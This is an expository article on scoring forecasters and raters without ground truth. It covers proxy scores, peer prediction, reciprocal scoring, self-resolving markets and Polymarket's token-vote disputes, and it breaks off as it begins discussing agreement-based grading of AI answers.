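Let S1 be the score a forecast deserves if the event happens and S0 the score it deserves if it doesn't. The method needs a score R1 to award when the signal says "yes" and a score R0 to award when it says "no". These should average out to the deserved score either way:

- If the event happens: (1 − e1)R1 + e1R0 = S1
- If it doesn't: e0R1 + (1 − e0)R0 = S0

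Multiplying the equation for S1 by (1 − e0), multiplying the one for S0 by e1, and subtracting eliminates R0. Similar steps eliminate R1. The results are:

R1 = ((1 − e0)S1 − e1S0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

R0 = ((1 − e1)S0 − e0S1) / (1 − e0 − e1)

For example, a person who says 80% should score 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If e0 is 10% and e1 is 20%, the formulas give R1 = 1.131 and R0 = 0.274. When the event happens, the signal is "yes" 80% of the time, so the person's average score is 0.8 × 1.131 + 0.2 × 0.274 = 0.96. A single score can be above 1 because only the average has to match the correct score.

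If the error rates are correct, forecasters are no longer penalized for being more accurate than the crowd. On the event with a 90% chance, the accurate forecaster would average 0.91 and the copier 0.87, the same as if they were scored on real outcomes.

This correction adds more luck to each score. The gap between R1 and R0 is the gap between S1 and S0 divided by (1 − e0 − e1). If both error rates are 40%, the gap is five times as wide as it would be with real outcomes, so a stable average requires far more questions. If the error rates add up to 100%, the signal is equally likely to be "yes" whether or not the event happens, so it carries no information and the formulas would divide by zero.

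The error rates have to come from the forecasts, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Liu and colleagues pick a forecaster at random and convert that person's probability into a "yes" or "no" by chance, so that a forecast of 70% becomes a "yes" 70% of the time. They then measure how often one, two and three randomly chosen forecasters all say "yes" to the same question. If p is the share of events that happen, these rates should be:

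- One forecaster: p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0
- Two forecasters: p(1 − e1)² + (1 − p)e0²
- Three forecasters: p(1 − e1)³ + (1 − p)e0³

Suppose the measured rates are 31%, 19.9% and 15.43%. Two solutions fit these rates exactly. In one, 30% of the events happen, e0 is 10% and e1 is 20%. In the other, 70% happen, e0 is 80% and e1 is 90%, which would mean that people are usually wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that counting matches among four or more people wouldn't help to choose between them. Whoever runs the scoring has to know whether more or less than half of the events will happen. Dawid–Skene and cultural consensus theory have the same ambiguity, although here this modest piece of outside knowledge resolves it.

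The method also assumes that the questions are similar enough to share the same error rates, and that each person approaches every question in the same way. Most importantly, it assumes that once the outcome is fixed, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. This assumption often fails for forecasts, even when nobody copies anyone else. If everyone sensibly gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, most of the signals will be wrong together.

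If all forecasters agreed on every question with complete certainty, any one forecaster would say "yes" as often as any two or three said it together. Solving the equations would then give error rates of zero, no matter how many of the answers were wrong.

### What happened when the outcomes came in

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on data from the third year of the Good Judgment Project, which asked questions such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election. They used forecasts made in the first week after each question opened. After cleaning, the data covered 98 questions and 426 forecasters.

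Witkowski and colleagues tested whether proxy scores could identify the better of two forecasters. They used the 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they set aside 30 random questions and used the real outcomes to see who had done better on them. They then scored both forecasters on up to 30 other questions, once with proxy scores and once with real outcomes, and checked how often each method picked the forecaster who had done better on the first 30.

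With 30 questions, the proxy scores picked the same winner 65% of the time and the real outcomes did so 71% of the time. These figures understate both methods, because 30 questions aren't enough to be sure who is better. Let c be the chance that real outcomes on 30 questions identify the better forecaster. Two separate sets of 30 will agree if both are right or both are wrong:

c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71

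This gives c = 0.82. Now let s be the chance that the proxy scores identify the better forecaster. They agree with the imperfect yardstick if both are right or both are wrong, so:

0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.65

This gives s = 0.73, so proxy scores on 30 questions picked the better forecaster about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for resolved questions. Witkowski and colleagues describe this as 89% of the accuracy of real outcomes, but that overstates the proxy's value, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Proxy scores improved on a coin toss by 23 percentage points and real outcomes by 32, so the proxy provided a little over 70% of the improvement that real outcomes did. The correction also treats all pairs as equally hard to rank. Some pairs are probably much closer than others, in which case 82% is somewhat too high.

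On the first four questions, proxy scores were slightly more accurate than scores based on real outcomes. A single outcome can easily favour the worse forecaster. If an event has a 70% chance, someone who says 90% will beat someone who correctly says 70% whenever the event happens, which is most of the time. Scoring them against a crowd forecast near 70% would favour the person who said 70%. Over more questions, this kind of luck averages out but the crowd's bias doesn't, and the proxy scores seemed to level off below the accuracy that real outcomes can reach.

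*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a similar advantage. In its study of 894 people, scoring forecasters against the crowd was a more efficient way to measure their skill than scoring them against real outcomes. The paper's simulations suggest this is because, under some conditions, a crowd average is a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome.

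Proxy scores did even better when Witkowski and colleagues calculated them on the same 30 questions they later used to judge the forecasters. These scores identified the eventual winner 71% of the time, as often as scores based on real outcomes from 30 other questions did. An organisation deciding whose forecasts to trust on its current questions may therefore learn as much from proxy scores on those questions as from a short track record on old ones.

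### Better at finding bad forecasters than good ones

In the Good Judgment Project, people chose their own questions and could update their forecasts whenever they liked. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) reports a more controlled study in which everyone forecast the same events at the same times. As Atanasov and Himmelstein describe it, 175 people made forecasts five times, at three-week intervals, on 11 events in politics, economics and public health. One question was who would win the 2020 US presidential election.

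People's average expected Brier scores correlated at 0.66 with their average real Brier scores. For individual forecasts, the correlation was only 0.56, because a confident forecast that turns out to be right gets an excellent Brier score even if it is far from the crowd.

These correlations use the same events for both scores. To test whether closeness to the crowd reflects a lasting skill, Himmelstein and colleagues split the 11 events into a group of five and a group of six in all 462 possible ways. Expected Brier scores on one group had an average correlation of 0.43 with real scores on the other. The simple squared distance from the crowd did about equally well, at 0.44. They say in their talk that this was almost as good as predicting people's real scores on one group from their real scores on the other. With so few events, though, real scores are not a very demanding benchmark.

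Both kinds of score separated poor forecasters from the rest more clearly than they separated good forecasters from one another. The halfway-point rule predicts this, because a forecaster who is far from the truth is usually also far from the forecast of a reasonably accurate crowd.

Himmelstein and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the scores to select forecasters. The person with the best expected Brier score in earlier rounds then forecast about as well as the average of a much larger group. That could have been luck, since the same person came first every time, so they also drew people at random from the top 50. Small groups from the top 50 made fewer large errors than small groups from the whole crowd. Large groups didn't benefit in the same way, because averaging many forecasts already removes most large errors.

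The participants could earn bonuses for their actual accuracy, and the Good Judgment Project gave its forecasters feedback on their actual Brier scores, so neither study shows how well crowd-based scores would work if people were trying to match the crowd. Himmelstein and colleagues also asked people to predict what others would forecast. This is close to reciprocal scoring, which pays people for such predictions.

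Atanasov and Himmelstein's review provides figures to compare with the out-of-sample correlation of about 0.44. People's Brier scores on one set of questions had correlations of 0.36 to 0.75 with their scores on another, depending on the study. Scores on tests of reasoning with number patterns had correlations of 0.15 to 0.34 with accuracy, so closeness to the crowd seems more useful than such tests. The size of people's forecast changes seems about as useful as closeness to the crowd, and measuring it requires neither outcomes nor a crowd. In the Good Judgment Project, people who changed their forecasts in small steps tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.45 on separate questions. These figures come from different people and different questions, so small differences between them mean little.

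### Tests on fourteen datasets

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, compared several kinds of proxy and surrogate scores on 14 datasets. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from a later US government forecasting competition, and seven from Prelec and colleagues' experiments on capitals, art prices and other topics. Each kind of score correlated at 0.8 or higher with people's real Brier scores on about half of the datasets where it could be used. None had a statistically significant negative correlation on any dataset.

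For each question, Wang and colleagues then averaged only the forecasts of the top-scoring 10% of people who had answered it, or of the top ten if that was more. The table shows Brier scores for some of the datasets, halved to match the scale used so far.

| Questions | Average of everyone | Best by proxy score | Best by surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World events, year 1 | 0.103 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
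| World events, year 2 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| State capitals, group 1 | 0.226 | 0.287 | 0.180 |
| State capitals, group 2 | 0.174 | 0.142 | 0.058 |
| Art prices, group 1 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.261 |

On world events, choosing people by either score reduced the error by a third or more. Some of that gain was possible without choosing anyone. For year 1, the average of everyone's forecasts, pushed towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.058, better than the plain average of either selected group.

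On the state capital questions, many people wrongly say that a state's largest city is its capital, but few wrongly say that it isn't. In one group, proxy scores favoured people who made the usual mistake, and the selected forecasts were worse than everyone's average. Surrogate scores helped in both groups, probably in part because the mistakes mostly go in one direction. The surrogate method can detect this as a high e0 and treat "yes" as weaker evidence than "no". It would have much more difficulty correcting a mistake that affected only a few of the questions or went in different directions.

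Neither score helped with the art prices. Only about 20 people answered those questions, so the "best" ten were half the group. Across all 14 datasets, the average answer from the people with the best surrogate scores was significantly more accurate than everyone's average on eight and significantly less accurate on one. When people were chosen by proxy scores based on the extremized mean, their average was significantly more accurate on seven and significantly less accurate on two.

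### Similarity to others in yes-or-no decisions

A version of the same idea works for people who give answers instead of probabilities. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) measure what they call decision similarity, which is how often a person gives the same answer as each of the others, on average.

Suppose one person is right with probability a and another with probability p, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, they agree if both are right or both are wrong:

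agreement = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

Now compare two people, who are right with probabilities a and b, with the same third person. The difference between their rates of agreement is:

(a − b)(2p − 1)

If the third person is right more than half the time, 2p − 1 is positive, and the more accurate of the two agrees with that person more often. If the third person is usually wrong, the sign reverses. Suppose the third person is right 70% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on 62% of questions, and someone who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. If the third person is right only 30% of the time, those figures become 38% and 46%, and the less accurate person looks better.

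Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets with known answers. The table shows how strongly people's ranking by similarity correlated with their ranking by accuracy.

| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma on skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| World events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
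| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The answers for the cancer cases came from patient follow-up or tissue samples rather than from other opinions. People whose decisions were most similar to others' on one set of cases were also more accurate than average on a different set, and 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify them. Similarity could identify accurate people because their decisions resembled one another's, while inaccurate people made different mistakes.

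Groups of three similar people also made better majority decisions than groups of three dissimilar ones. In these datasets, dissimilarity was mostly a sign of low accuracy, and the gain from more accurate members outweighed any loss of variety. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the usual advice to seek diversity.

On the cases that most people got wrong, being similar to others was no longer associated with being right. The method finds people who do well overall, but Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't find those who can solve these cases.

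Scoring by agreement can fail even when people are right on most cases, if a large subgroup shares a mistake. Kurvers and colleagues found no sign of this in their data, but the example of three textbook-trained raters and two specialists shows how it could happen. Each textbook rater agrees with the other two on every scan and with the specialists on 80%, averaging 90%. Each specialist agrees with the other specialist on every scan and with the textbook raters on 80%, averaging 85%. A hospital that kept the three raters with the highest average agreement would keep the textbook raters, who miss early-stage disease.

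## Paying people for agreeing with one another

The forecasters and doctors in the studies discussed so far were trying to be right, and researchers measured their agreement afterwards. People who know they will be paid for agreeing have a reason to give the answer they expect from others, even when they think it is wrong.

### Paying for matching answers

In the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players see the same picture and type words that describe it. They score when both have typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, report that the game has collected labels for more than 100 million images. But a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the species.

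Researchers call this kind of payment output agreement. Waggoner and Chen prove that it can draw out the players' common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. If both players base their answers only on common knowledge, neither can earn more by using anything else they know. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour.

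A rater can earn more by hiding what they know, even when the other rater knows it too. The following medical example is adapted from one of Waggoner and Chen's numerical examples. Rater A has a blood test that shows whether a patient is ill, but not how far the disease has progressed. Rater B has a scan that shows the disease only in its late stage. Each earns $1 if their answers match and nothing if they don't.

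| Patient's condition | Chance | A's honest answer | B's honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40% | Healthy | Healthy |
| Early-stage disease | 35% | Disease | Healthy |
| Late-stage disease | 25% | Disease | Disease |

Suppose A expects B to answer honestly. When the blood test shows disease, there is a 58% chance (35/60) that the disease is at an early stage and B will say "healthy". A therefore earns more by saying "healthy" too, even though the patient is certainly ill. B can work this out, and if A says "healthy" whatever the test shows, B also earns more by saying "healthy", even when the scan clearly shows late-stage disease.

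The two raters now match every time, whereas they would match 65% of the time if both were honest. They are wrong about the 60% of patients who are ill. When the disease is at a late stage, both know the patient is ill, but A doesn't know that B knows.

They would have done better to ignore their tests and always say "disease". That is the more likely answer from common knowledge alone, and their answers would match every time. Waggoner and Chen show that this kind of reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer when raters estimate an average and lose money according to the squared distance between their estimates. It may not lead to that answer when raters choose the most likely answer or a median.

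*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives a condition under which honesty is an equilibrium for questions with two answers. Each person must think that another person is more likely to have observed the same thing they did than the opposite, whatever they observed. Rater A's positive blood test does not meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, people can earn the maximum payment by all giving the same answer every time, without looking at the question.

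No payment rule that only compares people's answers can fully avoid these problems. Waggoner and Chen prove that no such rule can be guaranteed to reveal more than common knowledge unless the organiser assumes something about what people know. They also show that equilibria in which people ignore what they have seen are almost impossible to avoid.

### Peer prediction

Plain matching discourages people from reporting anything unusual, because an unusual report is unlikely to match a peer's. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction. The organiser has to know how common each observation is and how strongly one person's observation predicts another's. The organiser uses each person's report to calculate what that person should expect a peer to say, then scores this expectation against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule. People therefore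 do best by reporting what they saw, provided their peers are honest.

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, explain a later version of the method with a story about Halloween. A group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks each child which kind they got and pays them according to their own claim and another child's. One of the payment rules is:

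| | Other child claims M&M's | Other child claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You claim M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You claim gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Suppose M&M's make up 20% of the candy at one type of house and 70% at the other. A child who gets M&M's is probably at the second type, so there is a 59% chance that another child got them too. If the other child is honest, the expected payments are:

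- For honestly claiming M&M's: 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10, or about $0.92
- For falsely claiming gummy bears: 0.59 × $0.30 + 0.41 × $1.20, or about $0.67

A child who gets gummy bears expects about $0.90 for telling the truth and $0.57 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays $0.91 on average. But if all the children always claim M&M's, each gets $1.50, and if they always claim gummy bears, each gets $1.20. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium.

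Miller and colleagues argued that people would probably settle on honesty anyway, because they can't easily communicate or because they prefer to be honest. Gao and colleagues tested this by recruiting more than 3,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to play the candy game for real money. In most versions, groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of one another's claims in earlier rounds.

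When collusion paid better than honesty, most players settled on always making the same claim. The researchers then tried rules under which this collusion paid less or was no longer an equilibrium. One rule, for groups of four, paid a player most for agreeing with exactly two of the other three. If all four made the same claim, each earned $0.15, while honesty would have earned them an average of $0.50 each. These rules stopped players from colluding but didn't make them honest. Without peer prediction, most players told the truth consistently.

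The players had many rounds to learn to cooperate, and the instructions made clear that false claims were acceptable. People who rate something once, or who care about the answer, might behave better. Gao and colleagues conclude only that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than scheming. Garcin and Faltings (2014) report a more favourable result in *Swissnoise*. On their online polling platform, peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

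### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Miller and colleagues' method is hard to use because organisers rarely know the probabilities it requires. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, gets the missing information from the participants. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The payment for the answer depends on:

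log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

Suppose 40% of people say they have cheated on an exam, but the average prediction was that 25% would. With natural logarithms, someone who answers "yes" earns log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and someone who answers "no" earns log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. People also earn more for accurate predictions. The surprisingly popular rule uses the same comparison to choose an answer rather than to set payments.

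The method works because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has cheated will tend to think cheating is more common than other people do, and so expects more people to answer "yes" than the crowd predicts on average. In theory, this makes honesty an equilibrium if the crowd is large enough, though Prelec's guarantee strictly requires an infinite crowd. Other researchers have since designed versions for small groups.

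In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in an anonymous survey of psychologists about questionable research practices. According to Gao and colleagues, more of these psychologists admitted to such practices than those in a control group did. Nobody could check the answers, but a false confession seems less likely than a false denial, so the extra admissions were probably honest.

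Another approach uses people's answers to many tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule of this kind for two-choice questions in 2013, and others later extended it to more choices. The payment is:

agreement on the same task − agreement across different tasks

Suppose two teachers are each paid the rate at which their grades match on shared essays, minus the rate at which their grades match on different essays. If both pass every essay, their grades always match in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If they instead read carefully, pass 60% of the essays each, and agree on 80% of those they share, their grades for different essays match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so they earn 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28.

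This is the top half of the formula for Cohen's kappa, turned into a payment, so it also rewards shared mistakes. Take the earlier example of 100 scans, in which three textbook-trained raters miss all 20 early-stage cases and two specialists get every scan right. Suppose the hospital compares each rater with the other four and pays the average:

| | Plain matching | Same-task minus cross-task agreement |
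|---|---|---|
| Specialist who is honest | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Specialist who calls early-stage scans healthy | 0.95 | 0.39 |

The subtraction reduces a specialist's incentive to hide the disease but doesn't remove it. As long as most of the other raters learned from the same textbook, the specialist earns more by answering as if they had learned from it too.

### Why people can settle on a cheap cue

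Subtracting agreement across tasks removes the reward for always giving the same answer. But raters can also vary their answers according to something easy to see. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown give the example of students who grade one another's essays. Students can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all base their grades on one of these, they can agree very closely without reading the essays.

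Suppose half of the essays are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. If all the students pass the long essays and fail the short ones, they agree on every essay, while their grades for different essays match half the time, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 per essay. If careful readers also passed half of the essays but agreed on only 80% of them, they would earn 0.80 − 0.5 = 0.30 per essay, even though they had to read the essays.

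Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule that uses only the raters' reports and requires no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Such a rule pays the same for agreement about length as for agreement about quality if both produce the same pattern of reports. If careful reading takes effort and glancing at the length doesn't, there will always be some situations in which all the raters are better off judging by length.

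Their solution is to check some of the work. A teaching assistant grades a random sample of the essays, and students earn rewards for matching those grades. For the rest, they get a fixed reward whatever they say. Reading is worthwhile if the chance of a check, multiplied by the extra reward it brings, covers the effort:

chance of a check × (reward for careful grading − reward for using the cue) ≥ cost of effort

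Suppose careful students agree with the assistant as often as with one another. A check then pays them 0.30, while students who grade by length earn zero. If the effort of reading is worth 0.03, checking 10% of the essays is enough to offset it. A student's reward doesn't depend on what other students do, so careful grading is the best choice even if everyone else is lazy.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, paying for peer agreement on the unchecked essays does not reduce the number of checks needed for any of the peer-prediction rules they examined. In the example, careful students would earn 0.30 on every essay, or 0.27 after subtracting 0.03 for the effort of reading. If all the students graded by length instead, they would earn 0.50 on each unchecked essay. To make careful grading pay better, the assistant would have to check at least 46% of the essays instead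 of 10%.

The comparison includes the cost of checks but not the cost of rewards, which is reasonable for grades or points but less so for wages. It also requires a trusted person who can check some of the work. Such a person exists for many questions, though hiring them is expensive, but nobody can check even one answer to a question such as how many deaths a policy would prevent.

### Reciprocal scoring

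In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed a method for questions whose answers cannot be checked. They recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast.

Ordinary forecasting questions can't easily measure a policy's effect. For example, governments may be more likely to require masks when many people are dying in a pandemic, so someone who believes that masks save lives could sensibly predict more deaths if there is a mandate than if there isn't. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else the same. The policy's estimated effect is the difference between that forecast and the forecast without the policy. At least one of the two scenarios will never happen, so its forecast can't be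 checked against an outcome.

The researchers first tested whether the method reduced accuracy by using it on questions whose answers could later be checked. In early June 2021, people recruited online made ten predictions for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, they gave a middle estimate and four other points that showed how uncertain they were. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained in three randomly assigned groups.

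The Brier group could win $100 for forecasts closest to the real outcomes. The reciprocal group could win the same prize for forecasts closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The control group could win the same prizes by lottery. The table shows median errors on a scale where zero is the control group's average error, one unit is its standard deviation, and lower is better.

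| Group | People | Error of middle estimate | Error of all five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring, and both did better than the control group. On all five estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring, with a p-value of 0.03, so a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time by chance alone. The two scored groups spent similar time on the survey, with a median of 44 minutes for reciprocal scoring and 41 for Brier scoring, compared with 37 for the control group.

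This is good evidence that people will work for a reward that doesn't depend on the outcome. It is weaker evidence for scoring people against an ordinary crowd, because these participants were scored against a panel of proven forecasters. The researchers told participants that the forecasters were very accurate and that being accurate was the best way to win. They also offered the panel prizes for matching the real outcomes, which tied the target to the truth.

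Participants probably had little idea how the panel's forecasts would differ from their own. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the median forecast was about 122,000 in the reciprocal group and 118,000 in the Brier group, but 75,000 among the superforecasters. The reciprocal group seems to have made its own best guess, as the researchers wanted. People who knew the panel's habits might have copied those instead. The questions would also resolve within a few weeks, and participants had links to past data. Later uses of the method, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, have included events decades away, for which forecasters have much less evidence.

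### When predicting others leads to honest work

Karger and colleagues explain the theory with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is an equilibrium because, if all three forecasters give it, anyone who switches loses the prize.

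Now suppose that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one person will. If everyone also expects serious work to lead to the same answer, Bob and Charlie have to do it too. They don't need to know who the hard worker is, and the argument can apply to much larger groups.

The weakest step is the expectation that serious work leads to one answer. Two careful people can build different models of pandemic risk, and the easiest number for them to agree on may be the one in a famous report. Karger and colleagues also give a more mathematical version, in which each person gets an independent, unbiased estimate of the truth that becomes more precise with effort. In that model, people report their own estimates. But the model leaves out shared errors, which reciprocal scoring would not reveal.

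Karger and colleagues acknowledge four ways in which the method can go wrong:

- **Expected bias:** Someone who thinks the other group is too optimistic should give a more optimistic forecast than they believe. The proposed remedy is to recruit people with strong records, who are less likely to expect bias from one another.
- **Private information:** Someone who has read an untranslated article should ignore it if the other group won't find it. Large teams that share information make this less likely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
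- **Laziness:** People may do little work if they expect little from others. Organisers can require visible contributions to discussions, or have judges assess people's reasoning.
- **Cheating:** Friends in different groups can agree on their forecasts. Organisers can keep membership secret or compare people with several groups.

The 0.5% makes the remedy for private information look more secure than it is. Someone in the other group must find the article and also persuade enough colleagues to move the group's median.

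### The COVID-19 policy tournament

In the second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method as intended. They recruited two teams of about a dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting exercises. Over two weeks, the forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change those numbers. They worked alone for four days before they could see their teammates' views. Each person earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median.

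The teams ranked the policies in similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. In their combined forecasts, they favoured a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to make no difference that year.

Karger and colleagues treat the similar rankings as a sign that the method gives stable results. That seems right, but stability is a form of reliability, and reliable results can still be far from accurate. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the real number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but roughly 317,000 people had already died by the end of September. Forecasters had typically given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. Both teams had used published epidemiological models and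 news stories, so some of their agreement probably came from shared sources.

The forecasters could have ranked the policies correctly even if their totals were wrong. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research and found support for the low positions of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters ranked a stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. That may be true, but it also shows how hard it is to prove this kind of forecast wrong.

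An anonymous survey asked whether the forecasters had reported what they really believed. Of the 19 who replied, 12 said they always had. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even when they might have thought it inaccurate. Four had also adjusted for the other team's expected bias, and three had held back because they thought they knew something the other team didn't. So more than a third of the respondents, who were skilled forecasters with reputations to protect, had moved towards the answer they expected others to give.

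### Markets that settle themselves

In reciprocal scoring, people try to predict a group's forecasts without seeing them. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) instead proposes a market in which people forecast one at a time and can see every earlier forecast. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome, and each earlier person is paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. The last few people get a fixed fee, because too few people follow them for their forecasts to be judged.

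If r is the final forecast, q is a person's forecast and p is the one before it, the payment is:

r × log(q / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose the current forecast is 50% and someone raises it to 70%. If the market closes at 80%, they earn 0.8 × log(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.3 / 0.5), or about 0.17. If it closes at 40%, they lose about 0.17. A person who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd earns nothing from the easiest form of collusion, in which everyone always gives the same number.

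The last person has seen everyone else's forecasts and so should know more than anyone before them. People might exaggerate to pull the final forecast in their direction. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay if enough people with new information come afterwards, because their evidence outweighs the exaggeration. The proof assumes that everyone is rational, starts from the same background beliefs and has some information of their own. It also assumes that people's information is independent once the true answer is fixed.

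Ordinary prediction markets rely on similar assumptions in theory, but they pay according to the real outcome. If all the traders have read the same misleading report, those who believed it eventually lose money. In a self-resolving market, they would make money as long as later traders believed it too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares this to a bubble with no underlying value and argues that there is no reason to expect such a market to work.

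The same review describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so the market's success is little evidence of how people behave when they know their pay will depend only on later prices. Srinivasan and colleagues call practical tests the most important next step.

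### Token holders who vote on what happened

Even a market on a real event needs someone to declare the outcome. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a $750 bond, and others can challenge it (CoinDesk, 2025). If there is a dispute, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. According to a CoinDesk article reposted by cryptonewz (2025), voters stake their tokens and lose some of them if they vote against the final consensus.

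According to DL News, this system is based on the idea that collective wisdom is the best way to settle questions of fact. But the penalty creates the same incentive as the ESP game. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the correct answer is "no", but thinks there is a 70% chance that "yes" will win. Voting "no" brings a 70% chance of a penalty and voting "yes" a 30% chance, so a voter who cares only about the tokens should vote "yes". The weight of a vote also depends on how many tokens the voter holds. If a large holder seems likely to decide the result, smaller holders have a reason to follow, whatever they think is true.

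In March 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk reports that the probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% within about a day, and the market resolved to "yes" although there was no official agreement. Many users suspected that one large token holder had swayed the vote. Polymarket accepted that the result was unexpected, but said it was not a "market failure" and refused refunds.

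Other disputes were about what a question meant. In the summer of 2025, traders bet on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* recounts that the market first resolved to "yes" and then, after a challenge, to "no". Both results drew accusations of manipulation. Token holders had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, which gave voters an obvious answer to agree on, whether or not it best described the clothes.

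The sums later grew much larger. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market on a peace deal with Iran was in dispute. There was an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" peace. A vote can settle who gets the money in such a case, but it can't uncover a fact that the wording left open. In the minerals market, by contrast, anyone could check whether the governments had announced a deal.

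Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Polymarket faced a growing backlash from users over how it settled disputes. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) described a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. By then, Polymarket was trying to persuade American regulators and customers that its new US business was more disciplined, according to AP's *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026).

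## Grading AI answers by the agreement of models or people

Polymarket's token holders can lose money by voting for the unpopular answer. Language models that answer separately face no such penalty for disagreeing, but they can still agree on a wrong answer because they were trained on much of the same text.

People use agreement to grade AI answers in four ways:

- **Self-consistency:** A developer asks one model the same question many times and takes its most frequent answer.
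- **Cross-model agreement:** Several models solve the same problem separately, and the developer takes the most common answer.
- **Judge panels:** Several models read an answer that another model wrote and vote on how good it is.
- **Preference votes:** People read two answers and choose the one they like better.

Self-consistency and cross-model agreement usually need answers that are easy to compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Judge panels and preference votes can also grade essays.

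### Two findings that seem to conflict

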